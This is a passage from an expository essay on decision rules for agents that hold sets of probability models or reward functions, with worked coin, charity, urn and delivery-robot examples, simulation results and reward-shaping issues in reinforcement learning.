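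Baker and colleagues apply a similar idea to single investments by calculating how often each funding level appears in one of the three highest-ranked portfolios across all the weightings of the teams. High biofuels funding is in the top portfolio less often than mid funding (16% of weightings against 54%), but it is in the top three more often (79% against 66%). These percentages include the three portfolios that should have failed the dominance test, and a rank does not show whether the third portfolio costs $1 billion or $1 trillion more than the first.

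### When the set is too wide to remove anything

A critic can object that belief dominance eliminates no options when the agent knows least and most needs advice, since a range of 0.20 to 0.80 is already wide enough to keep all six coin options.

Mogensen develops this objection with a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could do as much good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. A donor who wants to do the most good, counting everyone equally, seems bound to pay for nets. Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow if we accept four claims:

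- Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their effects over centuries or longer.
- The evidence about those effects is too poor to justify exact probabilities, so the donor should hold a set of models.
- The donor should prefer one donation only if it has a higher expected value under every model in the set, as maximality requires.
- At least one model in the set gives the Make-A-Wish donation the higher expected value.

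To support the first claim, Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that estimate, raising the risk by one part in 10¹⁶ is enough to cancel out one saved life. Nets could affect the risk through population growth, technology or damage to the environment, and nobody can estimate such effects to sixteen decimal places.

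Even the direction of the effects is uncertain. Some studies find that when fewer children die, birth rates fall enough to offset the lives saved, while others find only a partial offset. A larger population might strain the natural world more, or it might produce more inventions. Each view is defensible, and some combinations imply that nets do more harm than good in the long run.

If the four claims are right, the donor has no reason to prefer either charity. This differs from indifference, because even making the nets ten times as effective would not settle the choice. A ranking rule such as Γ-maximin would not help much. It compares the lowest expected value of each donation, but the immediate benefit is so small beside the long-run effects that the answer would depend on setting the bounds more precisely than anyone can justify.

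Mogensen admits that the fourth claim, that the set must be so wide, rests largely on intuition, since there is no accepted theory of how wide a set the evidence calls for. The philosopher James Joyce has a counterexample to the simple proposal that the set should include every chance the evidence leaves open. A coin with a black side and a grey side comes from an urn in which every coin biased towards black has a partner equally biased towards grey. The coin's bias could be anything, yet the probability of grey is exactly 1/2. The nets would remain the better option if their long-run effects had a similar symmetry, but the evidence about population shows no such balance.

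E-admissibility might be more helpful than maximality if the donor has more than two charities to choose from. Suppose Make-A-Wish does more good than nets under some model because nets increase the population and a larger population is harmful. Under that model, a family planning charity would presumably do more good than either. If under every model some charity is better than Make-A-Wish, even if it isn't always the same one, then Make-A-Wish is never best and E-admissibility rejects it. If no single charity is better under all the models, maximality keeps Make-A-Wish, which is then in the same position as option 5.

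Donors can also split their money. If small donations do good in proportion to their size and the models form a credal set, some division among the other charities would beat Make-A-Wish under every model, so maximality would also reject Make-A-Wish. But Mogensen doubts that suitable charities exist, because family planning programmes may fail or have their own harmful side effects. He is also sceptical of projects aimed directly at the long-term future, since nobody can observe whether they work.

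### Exact estimates and nested sets

The orthodox Bayesian reply is that the donor should give precise estimates for the long-run effects anyway and maximise expected value as usual. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) attributes this reply to the philosopher Hilary Greaves's account of the problem. Mogensen thinks such estimates badly understate how uncertain we are. The donor would also have the same problem as the coin agent that had to guess p, because small and equally defensible changes in the estimates would reverse the answer.

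Hill (2018), in *Confidence in beliefs and rational decision making*, proposes using nested sets of probabilities. A small set represents everything the agent believes, including judgements it holds with little confidence. Larger sets keep only the judgements it is surer of. Hill compares this to consulting a few leading scientists, then all professors, then every active researcher. As the agent consults more people, they all agree on fewer claims, but it can be more confident in those claims.

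In Hill's approach, the stakes determine which set the agent should use. Suppose the coin agent thinks p is between 0.45 and 0.60, is more confident that it is between 0.28 and 0.70, and is most confident that it is between 0.20 and 0.80. For a trivial bet, it can use the narrowest range, which leaves only option 3. For a larger bet, it uses the middle range, which leaves four options. If its life savings are at stake, it uses the widest range, which leaves all six. The approach also works with Γ-maximin, where it limits extreme caution to decisions important enough to justify it.

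Hill argues that being more cautious when stakes are higher is reasonable. Someone who knows that at least 10 of the 100 balls in an urn are black might refuse to pay more than $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, yet gladly pay much more than 10 cents for a bet that wins $1. The standard argument for sets of probabilities depends on the assumption that the size of the bet doesn't affect the price per dollar. Hill sees no reason why a rational person must accept that assumption. When he weakens it to allow more caution as stakes rise, the other conditions lead to nested sets of probabilities.

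Nested sets address the general complaint that filtering is always too cautious or never cautious enough, but they may do little to help Mogensen's donor. If the donation could affect the survival of humanity, the stakes are as high as possible, so the donor should use the largest set, which rules out the fewest options. The donor could instead judge the stakes by the sum of money involved, but that ignores the long-run effects that caused the problem. Hill also leaves open how evidence should determine confidence, and therefore how wide the largest set should be.

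### Bracketing

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that donors set aside the consequences they are clueless about, and offers two ways to do this. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor ignores each person for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else (summarised in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, Impartial Partially, 2026). In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom the overall comparison is determinate and relies on those groups.

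A child who sleeps under a net clearly benefits. The donor cannot say whether any particular person born in a thousand years will be better or worse off, so bottom-up bracketing leaves future people out and ranks the nets higher. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over attempts to improve the distant future.

Bottom-up bracketing can violate statewise dominance, and our coin shows how. A policy would affect three people as follows, compared with doing nothing:

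| Person | Heads | Tails | Expected gain for p from 0.28 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −5 | −0.8 to 5.5 |
| Ben | −5 | +10 | −0.5 to 5.8 |
| Cal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +4 | +4 | +4 |

The policy might be good or bad in expectation for both Ana and Ben, so bottom-up bracketing ignores them. Only Cal's loss is left, so the donor rejects a policy that brings a total gain of 4 however the coin lands. Top-down bracketing avoids this mistake because the comparison is determinate for all three people together.

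Kollin and colleagues regard a different problem as the main objection to both versions, which is that their rankings can go round in a circle. For the bottom-up version, suppose three policies each give one person 1 unit for certain, another person nothing, and the third a bet that pays 5 on heads and −5 on tails:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | bet | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | bet |
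| C | bet | 0 | 1 |

The bet is worth between −2.2 and 2, so we cannot rank it against 0 or 1. Only Ana's results can be compared between A and B, and she does better under A. Only Ben's can be compared between B and C, and he does better under B. Only Cal's can be compared between C and A, and he does better under C. The donor should therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although all three policies produce the same total whichever way the coin lands.

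Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices protects the donor from cycling through the policies at a loss. That would remove the practical danger, but a donor choosing among all three policies still has no best one. The proposal also has a drawback for donors who care equally about everybody, because future people still matter to them and the effects on those people may be far larger than the effects that remain after bracketing.

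### Accepting the silence

The remaining response is to accept that the models don't determine which option to choose. Anthony DiGiovanni takes this view of long-run effects, according to *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which invites essays against his position. He argues that both formal estimates and informal best guesses about our effect on the future should be too indeterminate to show which actions do more good overall.

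A donor who accepts this can still buy nets. Maximality permits both donations, and the donor can choose between them for reasons other than the total good, such as a duty to help people in urgent need. The donor gives up only the claim that everyone who wants to do the most good must make the same choice. That is a serious loss for effective altruists, who try to rank causes by how much good they do, but the resulting position is close to the ordinary view that people may support any decent charity they like.

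Some people will doubt any argument about sets of models before they doubt that funding bed nets is better than funding wishes. They can treat Mogensen's conclusion as evidence that one of his four claims is false. Mogensen has some sympathy with this, since he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities. But he says he doesn't know how to defend a decision theory that supports those rankings, gives serious weight to the long-term future and accounts for how little we know.

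## Do the rules hold up over sequences of choices and new evidence?

An agent can make several choices that each look reasonable and still end up with a bad result overall. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrated this in 2010 with two bets on the same event, which the agent may accept or refuse one after the other. Suppose the event is that our coin lands heads, where the probability of heads p lies between 0.28 and 0.70 as before:

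| Bets accepted | Heads | Tails | Expected value | At p = 0.28 | At p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | 8.0 | −2.5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −3.0 | 7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Bet A is better than nothing only if p is below 0.6, and bet B only if p is above 0.4. The agent's range for p includes values below 0.4 and above 0.6, so belief dominance doesn't rank either bet against refusing it. The agent may therefore refuse A and then refuse B a minute later. If it refuses both, it gets nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed a gain of 5.

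An agent with a single probability never makes this mistake. Every value of p is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so such an agent wants at least one of the bets, even if the second offer comes as a surprise. Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities. A narrow set would also avoid the mistake, since an agent whose range ran from 0.45 to 0.55 would accept both bets. But Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo makes things worse for the coin agent, which has to refuse both bets if it applies the rule to each one separately.

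### Policies, promises and permissions

If the agent knows that both offers are coming, it can avoid the problem by comparing whole policies. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both in every state, so every filter removes the policy of refusing both. The other three policies remain, because accepting only A is best when p is below 0.4 and accepting only B is best when p is above 0.6.

This works only if the agent then sticks to one policy. An agent that makes each choice separately could refuse A, which is the first step of the permitted policy "B only", then refuse B, which is the last step of the permitted policy "A only", and end up with neither bet.

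Some defenders of sets therefore let earlier choices bind later ones, so that an agent that has refused A must accept B. The obvious objection is that refusing A changed nothing about B. A second agent that was never offered A would also hold nothing, have the same evidence about the coin, and have to accept or refuse B. If the second agent may refuse B, it is hard to see why the first may not. An agent that foresaw both offers can fairly reply that it chose a policy for its overall result and would lose that result by abandoning the policy halfway. An agent that refused A before it knew about B cannot give this reply, because it had no such policy.

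One can also accept that the agent may refuse both bets, but deny that this is a serious fault. Maximality permits the refusals without requiring them, and an agent that notices the certain 5 is free to take it. But the main attraction of a filter was that it protected the agent from options that are worse under every model, and a filter that the agent applies one choice at a time no longer gives that protection.

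### Working backwards through a decision tree

Comparing whole policies soon becomes impractical because each added choice multiplies the number of policies. The usual shortcut is backward induction, which starts with the last choices and works towards the first. An agent with a single model finds the best last step in each situation, replaces the situation with the value of that step, and moves one stage back. An agent with a set of models has no single value for each situation, so it keeps every last step that its rule permits and carries them all to the previous stage.

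*Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) illustrates this with a walker who may buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. Taking the waterproof is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather, and leaving it is worth 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. The walker's best guess is that the paper will forecast rain with probability 0.6, and that the probability of rain is 0.7 after a rain forecast and 0.2 after a dry one. Each model in the set gives 90% of the weight to this guess and 10% to some other distribution, which can be any distribution.

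There are six policies, four of which involve buying the paper. Working backwards with maximality, the walker finds that under every model, taking the waterproof is better after a forecast of rain and leaving it is better after a dry forecast. Of the four policies that involve buying the paper, only following the forecast remains. The walker then compares it with the two policies of not buying. If the paper costs less than 0.58, the walker should buy it. If it costs more than 1.58, the walker should not buy it and may take the waterproof or leave it. Between those prices, the walker may choose any of the three policies. Using the best guess alone would give a single cut-off at 1.20.

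A comparison of all six policies at once gives the same answer, but this doesn't happen with every rule. Huntley and Troffaes prove that the two methods agree on every decision tree exactly when a rule meets four conditions. Roughly, these are:

- If two options have the same payoffs in every state that is still possible, the rule treats them alike.
- Taking rejected options off the menu doesn't change which of the others the rule permits.
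- If the rule rejects an option from one menu, it also rejects it from any larger menu.
- Suppose some policies differ only in what the agent does if a certain event happens. If the rule would reject a step after that event, it also rejects in advance the policy that contains the step.

Maximality and E-admissibility meet all four. For maximality, the last condition follows from a short calculation. Suppose step y is better than step x under every model once event E has happened. Under any model f, the policy with y is then worth more in advance than the policy with x by

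f(E) × [V(y, f | E) − V(x, f | E)],

which is positive as long as f gives E a positive probability. Huntley and Troffaes assume that every model does. The argument for E-admissibility is similar but uses one model at a time.

Interval dominance fails the last condition. In their counterexample, the probability q of an event A lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a certain 1 and a bet that pays 3.5 if A happens and 1.5 if not. The bet is worth between 2 and 3, so interval dominance removes the certain 1. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets a different bet, worth 4q, whatever it had planned. Before the toss, the policy of taking the certain 1 is worth between 1 and 2, and the policy of taking the first bet is worth between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance keeps both policies. It compares only the ranges and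 doesn't account for the tails bet adding the same uncertain amount to both policies.

Huntley and Troffaes show that working backwards through a sequence of choices with interval dominance never discards a maximal policy, so an analyst can still apply interval dominance before maximality, as with single choices.

Their theorem compares complete policies, but an agent must still carry out the one it picks. In Elga's problem, both methods leave the same three policies, and an agent that mixes steps from two of them can miss the guaranteed payoff of 5.

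### When evidence makes a probability less precise

Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the highest lowest value, also fails the fourth condition. The reason involves an odd effect of evidence on sets of models. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles in each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. If X contains k black marbles, Y contains 10 − k, so

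P(black) = 1/2 × k/10 + 1/2 × (10 − k)/10 = 1/2

for every k. Now suppose the agent learns that the coin selected X. The probability of black is then k/10, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Learning that the coin selected Y has the same effect. The agent therefore knows beforehand that the result of the toss, whatever it is, will widen a precise 1/2 into the full range.

This effect is called dilation. The agent was uncertain about k all along, but that uncertainty cancelled out while the two urns were equally likely.

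Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that if the set of models is convex and some evidence dilates the probability of an event, the set must contain a model under which the event and the evidence are independent. Dilation lowers the bottom of the range, so under at least one model the evidence makes the event less likely. It also raises the top, so under another model the evidence makes the event more likely. If we move gradually from the first model to the second through their mixtures, we must pass one under which the evidence makes no difference. In the urn example, k = 5 is such a model. Dilation is therefore a risk whenever an agent can't tell whether two things are positively related, negatively related or unrelated, which is common.

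### Paying to avoid free evidence

For an agent with a single probability distribution, free evidence never does harm on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. If e stands for what the agent might learn, its best expected value without looking is

max over x of Σ P(e) V(x | e),

and its expected value if it looks first is

Σ P(e) max over x of V(x | e).

The expected value of choosing after looking at the evidence is at least as high as that of choosing without looking, because an agent that looks can still choose the same option whatever it finds. Suppose a fair coin selects urn X, which the agent knows is all black, or urn Y, which it knows is all white, and a bet wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white. Without looking, the bet is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1. An agent that first learns which urn the coin selected will bet only on X, which is worth 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5.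 Bradley and Steele note that evidence does not count as free if having it spoils something, as when a friend offers to reveal the end of a novel.

Suppose the agent that doesn't know how the marbles are divided uses Γ-maximin. If it doesn't look, the bet is still worth exactly 1. After it looks, the bet is worth between −1 and 3, so the agent refuses it and gets 0. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 1 to avoid looking.

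Good's theorem still holds under each value of k, provided that the agent then acts on that value. But a Γ-maximin agent acts on whichever value is least favourable, and this depends on what it learns. If the coin selected X, the worst case is that X has no black marbles. If it selected Y, the worst case is that Y has none and X has all ten, which is incompatible with the first case.

Dilation alone does not cause the problem. If the agent knew that X held between three and seven black marbles, the bet would be worth between 0.2 and 1.8 after looking. The probability of black would have dilated, but the agent would still accept the bet and have no reason to avoid the evidence.

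Bradley and Steele present the case as a conflict between three claims: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, that rational people may hold sets of probabilities, and that every plausible rule for such sets allows the payment. They resolve it by distinguishing rules that permit the payment from rules that require it. Under a rule such as maximality, which keeps all non-dominated options, the agent may either accept or refuse the bet after seeing the evidence. Staying ignorant looks worth a small price if the agent expects to refuse, but not if it expects to accept. Bradley and Steele prove that such a rule never requires an agent to pay and add that, given earlier results, no other rule for sets can do better.

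That guarantee is weaker than Good's. It can be strengthened for an agent that keeps to its policies, because looking and then betting, whatever the result, is worth 1 under every model, more than the agent can get by paying. Maximality applied to whole policies therefore rules out paying. Bradley and Steele's agent has to predict its later choices and cannot fix them in advance, so it is still permitted to pay.

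Bradley argues in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories* that the more elaborate rules discussed by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud all struggle to justify a consistent dislike of unknown probabilities over time. This is awkward because that dislike, as in Ellsberg's urn, is one of the reasons for using sets of models.

### Seidenfeld's example against Γ-maximin

Seidenfeld devised a sequential problem in which Γ-maximin does worse than an available policy under every model. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) gives an adapted version. An event E has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and a fair coin is independent of it. For a fee of 0.40, the agent can bet immediately that the coin and the event will match (heads and E, or tails and not E). It can also bet that they won't match, or take a certain 0.4. For a fee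 of 0.35, it can see the coin first and then bet on E, bet against E or take the certain 0.4. Every winning bet pays 1.

| Policy | Fee | Lowest expected value after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain 0.4 now | 0.40 | 0 |
| Bet now on a match, or against one | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| See the coin, then take the certain 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| See the coin, then bet on E after heads and against E after tails | 0.35 | 0.15 |

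The last policy is the same bet on a match at a lower price, and it is the best of the four by Γ-maximin's standard. But a Γ-maximin agent won't carry it out. Once it has seen the coin, a bet on E or against E might be worth only 0.25, so it takes the certain 0.4. Foreseeing this, it pays the higher fee to bet without looking and gets 0.10, although the last policy is worth 0.15 under every model. In the version that Kikuti and colleagues solve, the coin's probability of heads is also uncertain, between 0.4 and 0.5. Betting immediately then ties with looking and taking the certain 0.4, because both have a lowest value of 0.05.

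E-admissibility would rule out the certain 0.4 after looking, because at every probability of E, either the bet on E or the bet against it is worth at least 0.5. Maximality would permit the 0.4, just as it permitted option 5 in the coin problem. Γ-maximin would become consistent if the set were rectangular, which here means that the probability of E after heads could vary separately from its probability after tails. But the agent would then have to give up its knowledge that the coin and E are independent.

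Γ-maximin does not fail in every sequence. A Γ-maximin agent that foresees both of Elga's bets will accept A because it knows that it will then accept B. A alone could have an expected loss of 2.5, while the two bets together guarantee a gain of 5.

### The Ambiguity Dilemma

These examples are designed to cause trouble, so they give little idea of how much using a set would worsen an agent's results in ordinary learning. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) tested this by simulation in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*. The "ambiguity dilemma" is their name for a trade-off between representing ignorance well and making profitable decisions.

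*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, reports simulations in which computer players bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player sees four new tosses and may bet on the fifth. A random number δ between 0 and 1 sets the odds. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and not betting pays 0. If the probability of heads is p, the expected values of these bets are p − δ for heads and δ − p for tails. Each test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and the players remember every toss. The coin's probability of heads was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the test.

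One player starts with a flat prior, under which every bias is equally likely. After k heads in T tosses, its probability of heads is (k + 1)/(T + 2). The others start with a set of priors, from one that strongly favours tails to one that strongly favours heads. Their probability of heads ranges from

(k + 1)/(T + 100) to (k + 99)/(T + 100).

The width of this range is 98/(T + 100), which is 0.94 after four tosses, 0.49 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000.

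The original study tried nine decision rules for the players with sets. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, repeated the simulation with seven rules and 1,000 tests for each coin. They report how often each player made each choice. With the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the averages per 1,000 games were:

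| Player | Heads | Tails | No bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| α-maxmin, α = 1/4 | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| α-maxmin, α = 3/4 | 850 | 112 | 38 |
| Average of lowest and middle values, more cautious when the range is wide | 840 | 102 | 58 |
| Expected value at the probability nearest 1/2 | 835 | 165 | 0 |
| Γ-maximin | 830 | 93 | 77 |
| Interval dominance | 830 | 93 | 77 games decided at random |

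A player who knew the bias would bet on heads in about 900 games, almost exactly as the flat-prior player did. Interval dominance permits all three choices when δ lies inside the player's range, and the player then picks one at random. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the same choices in this problem, so the last row applies to them too.

The flat-prior player earned at least as much as every player with a set, whichever coin was used. Some players with sets matched it when the coin was not strongly biased, but the flat-prior player consistently earned more with the 10% and 90% coins. Among the players with sets, α-maxmin with α = 1/4 did best and Γ-maximin did worst.

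By a rough calculation from the design, a player who knew the bias of the 90% coin would expect to win about 410 over 1,000 games. Having to learn the bias reduces this by less than 1 for the flat-prior player, about 3 for the α = 1/4 player and about 8, or 2%, for the Γ-maximin player. Most of the loss comes early. Over the first five games, the Γ-maximin player would expect to win about three quarters less than an informed player, and the flat-prior player about 3% less. The difference would therefore matter a great deal to an agent that faces a few important choices and very little to one that faces thousands.

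Caution also failed to protect the players from losing money. Radzvilas and colleagues counted how often each player's total winnings were below zero, and the player using interval dominance was below zero most often, by a wide margin. The values of the two bets cancel, so choosing at random among the three options earns nothing on average, the same as not betting. But random choice makes winnings vary more, and a player who has won little early on has little to offset the losses.

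### Is the set to blame, or the priors in it?

*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) works through a game in which a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a player has seen eight heads in nine tosses, and δ is 0.7. The flat-prior player puts the probability of heads at 0.82 and bets on heads. The α = 1/4 player has a range of 0.08 to 0.98 for that probability and bets on tails.

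If the range runs from a to b, the α = 1/4 player's score for heads exceeds its score for tails by a + b − 2δ, so it bets on heads exactly when δ is below the midpoint of its range, here 0.53. The midpoint is always (k + 50)/(T + 100), which is the probability of heads for someone with a single prior concentrated around 1/2. The most successful player with a set of priors therefore made the same choices as an agent with that single prior. Its losses come from how slowly its priors respond to evidence, and a single prior can respond just as slowly.

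Sets of priors are still partly responsible for the slow learning, because representing deep ignorance requires including priors that respond slowly to evidence. The 98 in the width formula measures how slowly the most extreme priors respond. With 8 in its place, the player would learn much faster but would also start with a narrower range, as if they already knew something about the coin. With no limit on how slowly the priors could respond, the range would start at 0 to 1 and stay there however many tosses the player saw, a problem called inertia.

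Two other ways of learning from evidence made no real difference. Dempster–Shafer theory combines pieces of evidence into upper and lower bounds. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, it gives a range of 0.206 to 0.976, while ordinary updating gives 0.200 to 0.984. Radzvilas and colleagues found no detectable gain in profit from using it. Peden and colleagues tried Alpha Cut, which discards priors that made the observed tosses much less likely than the best prior did, and it did about as well as ordinary updating. A variant of Alpha Cut closed the gap for strongly biased coins but did poorly with the others.

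The simulations don't favour precise probabilities in general. Radzvilas and colleagues point out that countless single priors would do worse than the sets, and the theory of precise probability doesn't require a flat prior. They also suggest that the flat-prior player would be overconfident if it had to guess the share of heads in all 5,000 tosses of a test, because it would strongly expect a share near one half. That suggestion is wrong, because a flat prior over the coin's bias makes every share from 0 to 100% equally likely.

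A more serious limitation is that every test used a coin with a fixed bias, so the first few tosses were a reliable guide to the rest. Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that sets might do better when agents are also unsure whether the bias is stable or which outcomes are possible, but they leave testing this to other studies.

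## What happens when the candidates are reward functions?

In the coin problem and the energy study, everyone agreed on how good each outcome was and was unsure only about how likely it was. People who train AI systems often have the opposite problem, because they can watch what a system does but are not sure how to score it.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward function gives a number to each action in each state, such as 1 for delivering a parcel. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives three reasons why people struggle to write down a reward function. People can usually say which of two things is better but not by how much. They would need a number for every combination of state and action. They also tend to confuse how good a state is in itself with how good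 it is as a route to other states.

Developers can instead train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. The usual method assumes that the chance of someone choosing output y over output z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(z)]))

A gap of 1 between two scores means about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. With either method, developers often end up with several reward functions that fit what they know.

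### Dominance over a set of rewards

A policy's return is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards usually counting for less. For a policy π and a reward function r,

V(π, r) = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a),

where f(s, a) is how often the policy can expect to take action a in state s, discounted in the same way. These frequencies depend on the policy and the world but not on the reward function, so the return is linear in the reward. If r = λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ, then

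V(π, r) = λ₁V(π, r₁) + … + λₙV(π, rₙ).

The two-line proof for mixtures of probability models therefore works here too. If one policy's return is at least as high as another's under every reward function in an ensemble, it is also at least as high under every weighted sum of those functions with nonnegative weights, whether or not the weights sum to 1.

This depends on the goal being a sum of rewards. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, study other kinds of goals, such as exploring as evenly as possible. With that goal, choosing at random between two policies that explore different areas scores higher than the average of their separate scores.

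For a small example, suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel and loses c for each step it takes on a lawn. Its owner knows only that c is between 0 and 2. The robot has three policies, and the counts are discounted totals:

| Policy | Parcels | Steps on lawn | Return | At c = 0 | At c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 6 | 3 | 6 − 3c | 6 | 0 |
| Edge | 5 | 2 | 5 − 2c | 5 | 1 |
| Path | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

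Shortcut is best when c is below 2/3 and Path when it is above. Edge is never best, but it beats Shortcut when c is above 1 and Path when c is below 1/2, so neither dominates it. As with option 5 in the coin problem, though, randomizing does better. If the robot chooses at random before it sets out, taking Shortcut with probability 0.6 and Path with probability 0.4, it can expect 5.2 parcels and 1.8 steps on the lawn, which beats Edge at every value of c.

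When each reward has its own lower and upper bound, an analyst can test whether one policy dominates another without trying every combination of extreme values, which number more than a million for 20 rewards. For each state and action, the analyst subtracts the second policy's frequency from the first's, then multiplies a positive difference by the lowest reward allowed and a negative difference by the highest. The sum of these products is the first policy's smallest possible lead. If it is above zero, the first policy dominates the second.

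### Regan and Boutilier's non-dominated policies

According to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012), Regan and Boutilier call a policy non-dominated if it is the best policy under at least one feasible reward function. Despite the name, this is essentially E-admissibility, with the extra condition that the policy must be strictly better than every other. Shortcut and Path are non-dominated in this sense, but Edge is not.

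The difference in names matters less here because this theory allows randomised policies. Randomising can produce any average of the policies' visit frequencies, so the set of achievable frequencies is convex. If the set of reward functions is also convex, maximality and E-admissibility agree, and belief dominance differs from them only over ties. However, the agent has to randomise. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that this may be hard to explain in a field such as healthcare, where two patients in the same condition could receive different treatments at random.

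Each non-dominated policy is best within its own region of the space of reward functions, and flat boundaries separate the regions. Oh and Kim use this structure to list the policies. Their algorithm starts from any feasible reward function, finds its best policy, and finds the boundaries of that policy's region. It then steps across each boundary, finds the best policy on the other side, and repeats until it finds no new policies. The running time grows in proportion to the number of policies found, and in their experiments the algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than Regan and Boutilier's earlier one. The number of policies can be enormous, and is usually far larger than the number of states multiplied by the number of actions.

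The list can be used to compute minimax regret, which Regan and Boutilier recommend when a single policy is needed. Under Γ-maximin, the robot's owner would choose Path for its guaranteed 4, but would have a regret of 2 if the lawn didn't matter. Taking Shortcut with probability 1/3 and Path with probability 2/3 limits the largest regret to 4/3, whatever the value of c.

The owner could also answer a question about the reward. Regan and Boutilier ask whether a particular reward is above some number, choosing questions that are likely to reduce regret. Here, one answer to "Is c below 2/3?" settles the choice, although c could still be anywhere in a wide range. They found that very imprecise reward functions were often enough to identify good or optimal policies, as long as the questions focused on the rewards that mattered.

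### What happens when the units change

The robot's possible reward functions share a unit, since a parcel is always worth 1. Two reward functions from different sources may have no unit in common. Suppose policies A, B and C return (5, 5), (9, 2) and (4, 4), where each pair gives the return under a first and a second reward function. Now divide the first reward function by ten. That reward function still ranks the policies as before, but the combined verdicts change:

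| Rule | Original scores (A, B, C) | Verdict | After dividing the first reward by ten | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5, 5.5, 4 | B | 2.75, 1.45, 2.2 | A |
| Worst case | 5, 2, 4 | A | 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 | B |
| Largest regret | 4, 3, 5 | B | 0.4, 3, 1 | A |
| Dominance | – | Removes C | – | Removes C |

The three ranking rules compare numbers from different reward functions, so they depend on a point being worth the same in each. Multiplying one reward function by a positive number can therefore change their rankings, even though the policies are the same. Dominance is unaffected because it compares two policies under one reward function at a time, and the multiplication doesn't change which policy scores higher.

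Changing the units also does not change the set of policies that are best under some weighting, because it only changes the weights. A and B both remain in this set. But the share of weightings that favour A rises from 43% to 88%, so counting weightings does not solve the problem.

Worst-case rules also depend on the zero point. Subtracting 5 from the first reward changes the original returns to (0, 5), (4, 2) and (−1, 4), and the worst-case rule now selects B. The average and the regrets lead to the same choice as before.

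This is a practical concern, because programmers often add harmless terms to a reward function to speed up learning. In potential-based shaping, the programmer assigns a potential Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the system moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run these terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that the usual sets of plausible rewards contain many duplicates that differ only by such terms, and that training against the worst reward wastes effort searching through them. They keep one reward function from each group of duplicates and report higher returns and faster learning. They also prove that this leaves the worst-case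 value unchanged, provided the potentials are fixed so that the shift is zero. Otherwise the shift could determine which reward function counts as the worst.

A developer could rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1 over the available policies, but the choice between two policies would then depend on which other policies are available. In the original example, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.5 after rescaling. If C is removed, A and B both average 0.5, even though nobody should choose C.

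Reward models trained on the same people's choices are easier to compare, because a gap of 1 always corresponds to a 73% chance that those people choose the higher-scoring option. Between groups of people, though, this unit measures how consistently they choose, not how much they care.

### Ensembles in the training of language models

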